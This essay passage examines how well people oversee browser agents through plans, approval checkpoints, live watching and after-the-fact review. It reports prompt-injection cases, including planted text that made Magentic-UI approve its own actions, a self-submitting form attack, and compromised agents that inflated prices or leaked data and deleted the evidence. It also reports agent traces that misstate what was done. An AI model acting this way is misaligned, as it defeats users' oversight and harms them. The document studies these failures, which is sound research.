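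ChatGPT agent made it easier for users to leave while it worked. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (17 July 2025), the phone app notified users when a task was done. Users who thought a run was stuck could ask for a progress summary, or stop it and keep the partial results. They could also schedule a completed task to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning. OpenAI expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent required, to make it more useful while keeping it safe. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the team behind it, one speaker said that agents should eventually do things for people without being asked.

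The next two major releases put the agent back in the browser the user was using. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with an agent that it described as working with the user's "browsing context". SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026) reports that Google began rolling out auto browse to paying Chrome users on 28 January. The user could work in other tabs, but these agents were closer at hand than Operator had been, and Atlas kept a form of watch mode.

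By the summer of 2026, both companies were selling agents for people who were away from their computers. Google announced Spark at its I/O conference, and Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) describes it as a cloud agent that works even when the user's laptop is off. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) repeats this claim for subscribers in Australia, with the example of a parent who needs to find permission slips among school emails. Google then connected Spark to Chrome, so the agent could use either the user's browser or a remote one.

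OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI says the product can work on a project for hours. Its Scheduled Tasks can run once, at set times or in response to an event, and can use the browser to check websites each morning and report what changed. The user may not know that such a run has started. On a desktop computer, ChatGPT can also click and type in the user's apps in the background. OpenAI had separately introduced workspace agents, which teams share and which it says "can keep working even when you’re not."

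OpenAI dropped Atlas as part of the change. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it directed Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app for longer browser tasks and to a Chrome extension for help while browsing. OpenAI continued to support background runs, adding logins to the cloud browser in the same month that Atlas was due to close. In late November 2026, it still listed the cloud browser, including background runs, on its paid plans other than Go.

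The companies still tell people to watch. Anthropic advises users to "stay close to tasks with real consequences" and strongly advises against using its browser agents for financial accounts or medical information. On its help page, Google calls monitoring the most important protection for people using auto browse and says that Chrome's safeguards are not a substitute for it. The same page lists a limit of 200 multi-step tasks a day for subscribers to Google's most expensive plan. If each task took ten minutes, a user who ran all 200 would have more than 33 hours of browsing to monitor every day.

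## The view that users should be called only at chosen moments

Nobody can watch 33 hours of browsing a day, but a person might manage to answer a few questions about it. On this middle view, the user approves a plan, leaves, and returns only when the agent reaches a checkpoint, where it must stop and wait for an answer. If a 15-minute run has two checkpoints that take a minute each, the user spends two minutes on them, plus any time lost by interrupting other work, instead of 15 minutes watching.

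*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system built on this idea. The system asks the user to approve a plan before the run, approve consequential actions during it, and help when the agent gets stuck.

### Approving the plan

A request to Magentic-UI goes first to the Orchestrator, an AI agent that directs several others, including one that uses the browser. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a step-by-step plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for a different plan, and the run doesn't start until they accept one. Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning, and give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The Orchestrator might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can correct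 the plan before the agent wastes time.

Approving a plan takes little effort at this stage because the user is still at the screen. The plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks. But the browsing agent can take many actions within one step, and Mozannar and colleagues often found it doing more than the step described. A plan may also have to change during a run, for example because a product has sold out. Magentic-UI then asks the user to approve the new plan, so they may have to come back anyway.

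Reading a plan might at least teach the user when to trust the agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant that used GPT-3.5-turbo. The participants worked on six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the assistant's plan, while others had to accept it. Within each group, some checked the actions one by one and others let the assistant carry them out automatically. The study counted participants as right about a plan if they trusted one that experts had given the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating.

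Taking part helped people fix faulty plans and mistakes in execution, but it didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. This could happen because the software turned each main step into a single action, so a step that read well but covered two currency exchanges might produce only one. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

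GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones probably write better plans. Also, all three high-risk tasks came with faulty plans and all three low-risk tasks with correct ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from that of the plan's quality. Even so, a user's approval is weak evidence that a plan is right.

### Approving consequential actions

Before each action, Magentic-UI runs a check called the action guard. The developers label every type of action in advance according to whether it can be undone:

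- Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead.
- Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent asks.
- Clicking a button may be irreversible, since one button opens a menu and another places an order. A second AI model examines the proposed click and decides whether to ask.

The user can take over the browser at any time, even if the agent hasn't asked them to. For example, they can pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, then tell the agent what they changed and let it continue.

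Twelve people tried the system by running three tasks at once. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had asked for. Four wanted an option besides approving or refusing.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake update notices and prompt injections, and none succeeded against the default version. Approvals don't explain all of this result, because the agents also ran in isolated containers and used a browser without any of the user's logins. With the protections switched off, planted text caused the system to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, which shows that approvals protect the user only if the agent can't grant them itself.

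Another Microsoft team trained the model itself to stop for the user's permission. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) describe a browser agent small enough to run on the user's own device. It should stop at "critical points", which they define as binding transactions or agreements that need the user's permission because they use personal information, communicate on the user's behalf, or are hard to reverse. When booking a flight, the agent should stop after finding the flight and before buying anything.

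Awadallah and colleagues produced training examples by having one AI agent browse while another supervised it. When the supervisor judged that the task had reached a critical point, the software disabled every action except stopping, so that the browsing agent would reason about why it had to stop. Fara-7B then learned to imitate both the reasoning and the stop.

In a test on copies of 11 popular websites, Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19 of 23 tasks. In two of the other four, it marked an email as read. In another, it liked a post after the user had asked it to like the most recent post on their homepage. In the last, it published a post without confirmation. Only that failure is clearly serious, but 23 tasks are too few to estimate how often it would happen. The score also doesn't measure how often the agent stopped needlessly. It would have been higher if the agent had asked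 the user to approve the like they had just requested.

Fara-7B's training examples never went past a critical point without simulated approval, and the agent was built to hand control back to the user there. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained its successors to complete irreversible actions once the user agrees. They built six artificial websites, including an email service and a marketplace, so that the training runs could include such actions without affecting anyone.

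The user can also agree in advance. If they provide everything needed to register for a workshop but don't give permission to submit, Fara-1.5 should fill in the form and ask. If they add "Submit it", the agent should submit the form without pausing. This saves the user from having to come back, but they give permission without seeing the completed form. If the agent has picked the wrong workshop, nobody will notice before it submits the form.

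### Questions when the agent is unsure

Agents may ask users for help as well as permission. The Orchestrator in Magentic-UI treats the user as another member of its team and can assign them a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA or choosing a substitute for a sold-out product. It is instructed to do its best with the other agents before asking the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on which interruptions were worthwhile.

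They measured the effect of such help with a simulated user, a second AI model that commented on plans and answered questions. The test used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Working alone, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of them. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9%. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those. With a simulated user that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

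That is a large gain for so few questions, but they may not have produced most of it. The better-informed simulated user also gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, when Magentic-UI failed to provide one. If all those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. They probably weren't all right, but the reported figures don't show how many were. A simulated user also answers immediately and has no other work to return to. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the system made real people more productive.

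Their timings suggest that an agent could ask for help when a task is taking much longer than usual, instead of trying another approach. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and failed runs took 237, so an agent that has already run for an unusually long time is more likely to be failing.

### When an interruption pays

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, gave a general way to decide when a program should consult its user in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's email and could help schedule meetings mentioned in it. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The best choice was to do nothing when the probability was low, ask when it was intermediate, and act when it was high.

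A browser agent that is about to act has a simpler choice, since it can either go ahead or ask. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, L the loss in minutes if nobody does, and c the cost of the interruption in minutes. Going ahead loses pL minutes on average. Asking costs c, plus p(1 − d)L for the mistakes that the user misses. Asking is therefore better when

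p × d × L > c

This assumes that a caught mistake costs nothing more to fix and that the user never refuses a correct action. Here is an invented example in which an interruption costs 2 minutes:

| Action | p | d | L | p × d × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 0.02 | 0.5 | 300 | 3 | Yes |
| Apply a search filter | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.4 | No |
| Send an email, when the user approves out of habit | 0.02 | 0.2 | 300 | 1.2 | No |

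The agent is five times as likely to make a mistake with the filter as with the email, and the user is more likely to notice, but a filter mistake wastes only 5 minutes. Sending the email without asking loses 6 minutes on average, compared with 6.8 for asking a distracted user, so the last row doesn't mean that the email is safe to send unchecked. If writing the email takes 4 minutes, the user should write it themselves.

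Microsoft's designs apply only parts of this rule. The action guard and the critical points sort actions by type, which is a rough guide to L, and Magentic-UI prompts the user when there are signs that p is high. But the Fara-7B test counted marking an email as read as a critical point, even though its L is close to zero. Neither design estimates how likely the user is to catch a mistake or what they are doing when the request arrives.

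### Approval fatigue

The value of d probably falls as people get used to approving things. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant requests produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent, though they don't measure this. The better evidence comes from older kinds of warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to show that people's attention to repeated security warnings declined over a five-day working week. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

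Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for letting software make some of these decisions. The figure is consistent with people approving requests without reading them, but doesn't prove that they do. If 2% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong, a user who catches every mistake will still approve the other 98%.

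The other 7% could be an argument for asking. If every refusal caught a mistake, p × d would be 0.07, and with c at 2 minutes, asking would save time overall whenever the average loss was above about 29 minutes. But some refusals are probably changes of mind or matters of taste, so p × d is likely to be lower. To estimate d, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the approved actions were wrong.

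Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who used Magentic-UI missed errors even though they had approved its plans and actions. Checkpoints may also make people more relaxed about everything between them. One participant in a study by Mozannar and colleagues reported feeling confident running several tasks in the background because the system seemed to have many safeguards. The same participant noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website but decided to trust it.

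### Returning to interrupted work

Reading a request and clicking a button might take only 20 seconds, but c also includes the time the user needs to return to their previous task. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Horvitz logged how people at work responded to email and instant-message alerts. On average, people spent nearly 10 minutes on the interruption and another 10 to 15 minutes before they returned to focused work on the original task.

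If c were 10 minutes instead of 2, asking about the email would be worthwhile only if a mistake would lose the user more than 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. Ten minutes is probably too high for an approval request, because some of the time that Iqbal and Horvitz recorded went on other useful work, and a yes-or-no question shouldn't draw people in as an email conversation does. But two minutes could easily be too low for someone in the middle of difficult work.

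The user also has to work out where the agent is in its task. Four of the Magentic-UI participants found this easy, and one liked that the system always summarized what it had been doing. Two others found it difficult, and one of them said that if they missed the moment, "it's hard for me to go back." Two participants suggested a summary of each task's status.

An agent can lower c by choosing when to ask. One of Horvitz's principles was that a system should consider the user's attention when timing its help. A request that waits until the user finishes a paragraph or a meeting disrupts them less, although the run is paused until then. The agent can also ask several questions at once, which two Magentic-UI participants preferred. Five participants wanted more clarifying questions about vague tasks, such as what their budget for a restaurant was, and an agent can ask most of those before the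 user leaves.

### Fewer, better-placed requests

Defenders of checkpoints can reply that fatigue comes from asking about trivial things. Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate human attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, moments of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user. They add that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late.

The rule supports this reply. Suppose a run contains ten search filters and one email, and the agent asks about all eleven. Each question about a filter takes 2 minutes and saves 0.4, so the user loses 16 minutes on the ten. If those questions also reduce the user's attention until d for the email is 0.2, the user loses another 0.8 minutes on that question. If the agent asked only about the email, while d was still 0.5, the user would gain a minute. Vance and colleagues' experiment gives some reason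 to think that attention can recover, since it partly recovered between working days when people saw no warnings.

But an agent that asks less often must still ask when it matters. Operator failed to ask in 8% of the cases that needed confirmation, and Fara-7B published a post without asking. Mozannar and colleagues give no separate accuracy figure for the model that judges ambiguous clicks, so it is hard to know how many important clicks it allows without asking the user.

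Asking less often also doesn't raise the share of mistakes among the remaining requests. If 2% of emails are wrong and the agent asks the user to approve one a day, the user will see a bad one about every 50 days. Someone who has approved 49 good emails in a row may not read the fiftieth carefully, even though the agent asks only once a day.

Asking would help more when a mistake is unusually likely, for example when the recipient is new or two contacts have the same name. If 10% of those emails are wrong and the user catches half the mistakes, each question saves an average of 15 minutes, not counting the time the interruption takes. This depends on the agent recognising when it is uncertain, which it may not do if a prompt injection has convinced it that the attacker's address is the right one. The request should therefore show the full address and the text of the email, not just the agent's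 description, which may be as wrong as Operator's description of the planted survey email.

The agent can also save emails as drafts and ask about several at once. Even if d is only 0.2, reviewing three drafts together is worth 3.6 minutes, so the interruption is justified if the user can finish all three and return to their own work in less than that, or 1.2 minutes per email.

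## Do people who supervise a running agent catch its errors?

Watching an agent is worth the time only if the user notices mistakes soon enough to stop them. In the earlier calculation, watching a 15-minute run was worthwhile if a serious error would waste more than 300 minutes, but that threshold is correct only if the user catches every such error in time. If they catch half, the threshold rises to 600 minutes, and if they catch one in ten, it rises to 3,000 minutes.

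Psychologists have studied people monitoring machines since the 1940s. Experiments with browser agents are recent and few, so some of the evidence comes from studies of radar operators and programmers.

### Radar screens, control rooms and cockpits

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well Royal Air Force radar operators kept up their attention. He built a large clock face with one pointer that moved in small jumps about once a second. Participants had to press a button when the pointer made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular moments. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and people's accuracy dropped noticeably after about half an hour. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency in that half hour.

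Watching a browser agent is easier than Mackworth's task in some ways, because many runs end well before half an hour and the screen keeps changing. But Mackworth's participants knew exactly what to look for. An agent's mistake might be a wrong date, a missing item or a price from the wrong website, and the page would still look ordinary. The user has to compare the page with what they wanted, which takes more thought than spotting a double jump.

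In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's work to industrial plants and aircraft. She argued, without running an experiment, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. The radar figure alone doesn't support so strong a claim, since an operator who has lost 15 percent of their efficiency presumably still catches most of what they caught before.

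Bainbridge's central irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't do this in real time if the computer decides faster and weighs more information than a person can. Forcing operators to stay active doesn't solve the problem either. Some plants made them keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. OpenAI's watch mode likewise required users to stay active but couldn't ensure that they were paying attention.

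Her argument only partly fits browser agents. The user often knows better than the agent which shoes they want, and can usually pause a run without harm, whereas a crew can't switch off an aircraft in the air. But her account of taking over control does apply. She noted that operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A user who looks up from other work has had no such preparation, and must work out what the agent is doing before they can tell whether to stop it.

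People also check less when they have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, in which people monitor an automatic system less closely than they should. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. Experts were complacent too, and simple practice didn't cure it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's bad advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, which is discouraging for companies whose main advice to users is to monitor the agent.

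A pilot's other tasks are at least part of the same flight, but a browser user may be writing an unrelated report in another window, with nothing to remind them to check on the agent. If they only watch the agent, they avoid this distraction but face the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found, at least on a long run.

### Noticing mistakes during a run

The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people with divided attention. (Their two later studies had people check finished runs.) Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all new to Magentic-UI, each supervised three live tasks at once. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

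| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was on the screen.

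The aquarium task went worst. The agent couldn't find the youth price, so in six attempts it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

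These figures don't measure how well constant watching works, because nobody in the study watched a single run from start to finish. The study also had no control group, so the figures can't show how many more results would have been wrong without supervision. And a wrong result doesn't always mean the person missed the error. The three who noticed the invented price still ended up with a wrong answer, and one participant saw a mistake in the recipe list but considered the result acceptable. The study does suggest that someone running several agents may miss an assumption that appears on the screen only briefly, since a person who looks at three runs in turn sees each of them for at most a third of the time.

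*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to watching one browser agent. Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of the browser agent Operator doing eight others, on websites that contained 16 kinds of dark pattern. They could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved of what Operator was doing, or skip it if they disagreed. They didn't know the study was about dark patterns.

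People avoided 10 of the 16 patterns more often when supervising Operator than when working alone. Four rates stayed the same and two fell. (Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 tasks, which seems to count the ties.) These are some of the larger changes and some of the patterns that still caught most people:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
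|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, about 11 people stand behind each percentage, so one person changes it by about nine points.

This is the best evidence in favour of watching, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from watching. The study compared people supervising Operator with people working alone, not with Operator working alone, and Tang and colleagues had chosen Operator because it avoided dark patterns better than the other agents they tried. Participants also often ended a task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This counted as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. Someone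 could therefore score very well by stopping every run at the start, but they would have to do all the tasks by hand.

The participants noticed slightly less when they were supervising. They reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Someone supervising this way could catch Operator clicking the wrong button but miss a better product next to the one it selected.

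Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, which is encouraging for checkpoints. But each session lasted only about an hour, too short to show what happens after weeks of such requests. Participants also watched recordings without the long waits of a live run, so the study provides little evidence about boredom.

People can miss mistakes even when they have plenty of time to look. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked, but they fixed the defect in only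 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Finding a bug in code is probably harder than finding the wrong pizza in a cart. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Browser users are more like the advanced programmers when ordering their usual groceries than when filling in an unfamiliar government form, but an agent could save them the most time on tasks like the form.

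Participants readily found defects when a failed check pointed to them. Seeing a failure may also have made them more careful briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and overall, participants fixed silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. But if the result holds up, one correctly done task could be enough to make people less careful.

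Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so software that uses keystrokes or mouse movements to check that a user is supervising could wrongly flag the most careful users as idle.

### Noticing attacks

People do even worse when somebody is deliberately deceiving them through the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised. These were mostly chat assistants with tools and files, rather than browser agents with a live view. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, replying to emails or booking transport. In the transport task, the agent inflated a price to push the user towards a particular company. In the email task, it sent private information in an automatic reply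 and then deleted the evidence.

The researchers gave participants one of three kinds of warning. After the tasks, they asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task after suspicious output | 25.0% |

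Only 2.7% correctly described an attack. Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants had said they often checked AI systems' output.

Most surprisingly, only 25% of people reported anything unusual even when the alert stopped their work and made them acknowledge it. The comparison between warnings is shaky because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The tutorial also encouraged people to concentrate on the task, and some may have noticed something but forgotten it by the end. Users might be more alert when their browser has just warned them that they are on a sensitive site. Even so, 8.6% is very low for a question that accepted "Unsure" as an answer.

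Li and colleagues asked their question afterwards, so we can't tell from the answers whether people became suspicious in time. Timing would have mattered a great deal in the email task, because anyone who became suspicious after the reply was sent could no longer protect the information and would not have found the reply either.

Some attacks, like the one on Comet described earlier, are invisible until the agent acts on them. Researchers at the University of Washington describe a proof of concept in which a user asks an agent to summarize a safe page that has a malicious site embedded in it. The malicious site has a hidden instruction to include that site's contents in the summary and then enter the summary into a form. Until the agent reaches the form, the user sees it summarizing the page as asked. The form submits itself, so there is no final click for the user to prevent.

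### Time to react

Suppose that g is the time between the first visible sign of a mistake and the moment the harm is done, n is the time the user takes to notice it, and r is the time they take to understand it and press stop. Watching can prevent the harm only if

n + r < g

With the self-submitting form, g is close to zero, but with an ordinary email it depends on the agent's speed. Suppose the agent writes a 120-word email, leaves the draft on the screen for one step and then sends it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read the draft. An agent that takes 28 seconds a step, like the slower one described earlier, gives them almost enough time to read it but none to decide what to do. One that takes 2.5 seconds gives them time to read ten words. They might spot a completely wrong address, but probably not a wrong figure in the third paragraph.

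People lose some of this time to split screens. Eight participants in the study by Tang and colleagues described switching between Operator's written plan and its browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One saw it pick a product and assumed it was the cheapest. In the formula, looking at the wrong panel increases n, and having to guess the reason for a choice increases r.

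There is little direct evidence on how often people stop a live browser agent in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends that tests of human oversight measure how often people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they use and whether they recover from the damage. For browser agents, this would mean having people watch live runs, some with a planted mistake, and recording when the mistake becomes visible, when the person presses stop and when the harm would occur. The runs without a mistake would show how often people stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Including a group that leaves the agent alone would show how much watching helps.

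Slowing the agent down would give users more time to check its actions. Bainbridge wrote that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. With an extra 30 seconds of reading time at every step, the 15-step browser run in the earlier example would take more than eight minutes instead of 37.5 seconds, and the user would have to watch all of it.

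A faster option is to delay only actions that are hard to undo. If the agent waits 30 seconds before sending the email and doesn't slow down anywhere else, the run takes just over a minute. As with a checkpoint, the software has to recognise which actions need the delay. But if the user is away, the email goes out after 30 seconds, whereas a checkpoint would still be holding it when they came back.

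## Is checking the result afterwards cheaper than watching?

Checking an agent's work afterwards usually takes less of the user's time than watching it. In the controlled experiment described below, people spent just under four minutes judging a finished run. In the benchmark described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median run on everyday errands lasted almost ten minutes. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. But people in the experiment also accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

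### What a reviewer looks at

After a run, the user can read the agent's final answer, go through its trace, or open the website. Suppose the agent has filled a cart with a pizza and two side dishes. The final answer is a message that the order is ready, and the trace is a list of clicks with screenshots. Only the website shows what the restaurant will charge for. In the failed pizza order described earlier, anyone who opened the cart could have noticed the missing item in seconds.

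Traces can be wrong too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to review runs by three agents, including ChatGPT agent. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one travel booking, the list gave 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

Reading a whole trace is also inefficient. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs step by step. The average run had 12.3 steps, but a reviewer needed only 3.1 of them to verify the answer. The rest included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Links to the agent's sources are shorter but leave out information. If the agent sorted apartments by price and filtered them by location, the link may open the page without either setting, and the reviewer has to apply both again.

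A wrong result can look right because a wrong step often produces the same kind of answer as a right one. One agent in the HANSEL data looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park, Michigan, instead of Detroit, but the user would still have received an address. An agent may also make a choice without mentioning it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that Magentic-UI assumed a family lived in Washington State when a museum listed all its prices on one page, but assumed they didn't when getting the residents' price meant ticking a box. It took the easier path both times, and both totals looked sensible.

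*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often agents take bad steps on the way to a good outcome. The study tested three models as customer service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, then had an AI model check the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these successes contained a violation, such as breaking a company rule or giving the customer invented details. The AI judge may have made mistakes, and these agents weren't doing errands on websites. But someone who checked only that the final booking was right would have missed most of what the judge found.

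Some bad steps do no harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes runs with perfect scores in which an agent skipped a calculator it was supposed to use. In one example, it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507 without the calculator. A user reviewing a single purchase can ignore the skipped step, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next hundred purchases.

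### Three summaries of a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues followed their study of live supervision with two studies of finished runs. In the design-probe study, an exploratory test of three designs, 12 people judged answers that Magentic-UI had already produced to research questions. They could say that an answer was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell. They always had the original trace, plus one of these summaries:

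- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A specification listed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions, such as that a family didn't want guest passes with its museum membership.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Seconds per wrong answer | Right answers judged correctly | Seconds per answer overall | Estimated seconds by hand |
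|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 | 92% | 391 | 451 |
| Citation | 52% | 294 | 83% | 390 | 460 |
| Specification | 65% | 542 | 100% | 525 | 425 |

The specification looks best for finding errors, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to find. The scoring varied too, because "insufficient information" counted as a right response to both wrong answers in the citation tasks but to only one of the two in each of the other sets.

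The last column shows how long participants estimated, before each task, that it would take them by hand. Their estimates averaged 7.1 to 7.7 minutes. Reviewing took 6.5 minutes with the flowchart or the citations, about a minute less than the estimate. With the specification, it took 8.7 minutes, more than a minute and a half longer than the estimate. A user who then found an error would still have to fix it.

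That comparison probably understates how much time reviewing saves. The review times include thinking aloud and typing answers, and the average estimates for manual work may be too low because the longest option was "10+" minutes. Participants also didn't take noticeably longer to review the tasks that they expected to take longer by hand. If that is true of tasks in general, reviewing saves the most time on long ones. But one respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI," which seems fair for a question that takes seven minutes.

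### The controlled study

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the usual Magentic-UI trace. Half of the runs had produced wrong answers. This time they balanced the tasks between the interfaces, so neither had an easier set.

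| Measure | Usual trace | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence in wrongly accepted answers (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The two confidence averages differ by 1.18 points and the typical spread of individual ratings is about 1.3 points, so g is 0.85 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

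The interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, and with 12 people it is wide. The new interface could have made people's judgments moderately worse or much better, and their work far slower or far faster. The increase in confidence is the clearest result, but its interval only just excludes zero.

The reported averages imply that, with either interface, people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted the other 11. The overall score rose only because people using the usual trace rejected two right answers, while nobody using the new interface rejected any. So the new interface didn't help people catch more errors, and they felt surer about the ones they missed. It may have helped them work faster, since the average time to correctly reject a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

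Participants also worked under a soft five-minute limit. A timer then turned red, and a researcher gently reminded anyone who hadn't noticed, but they could continue. The averages therefore show how long people spend checking under mild time pressure, and a thorough check might take longer and catch more. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

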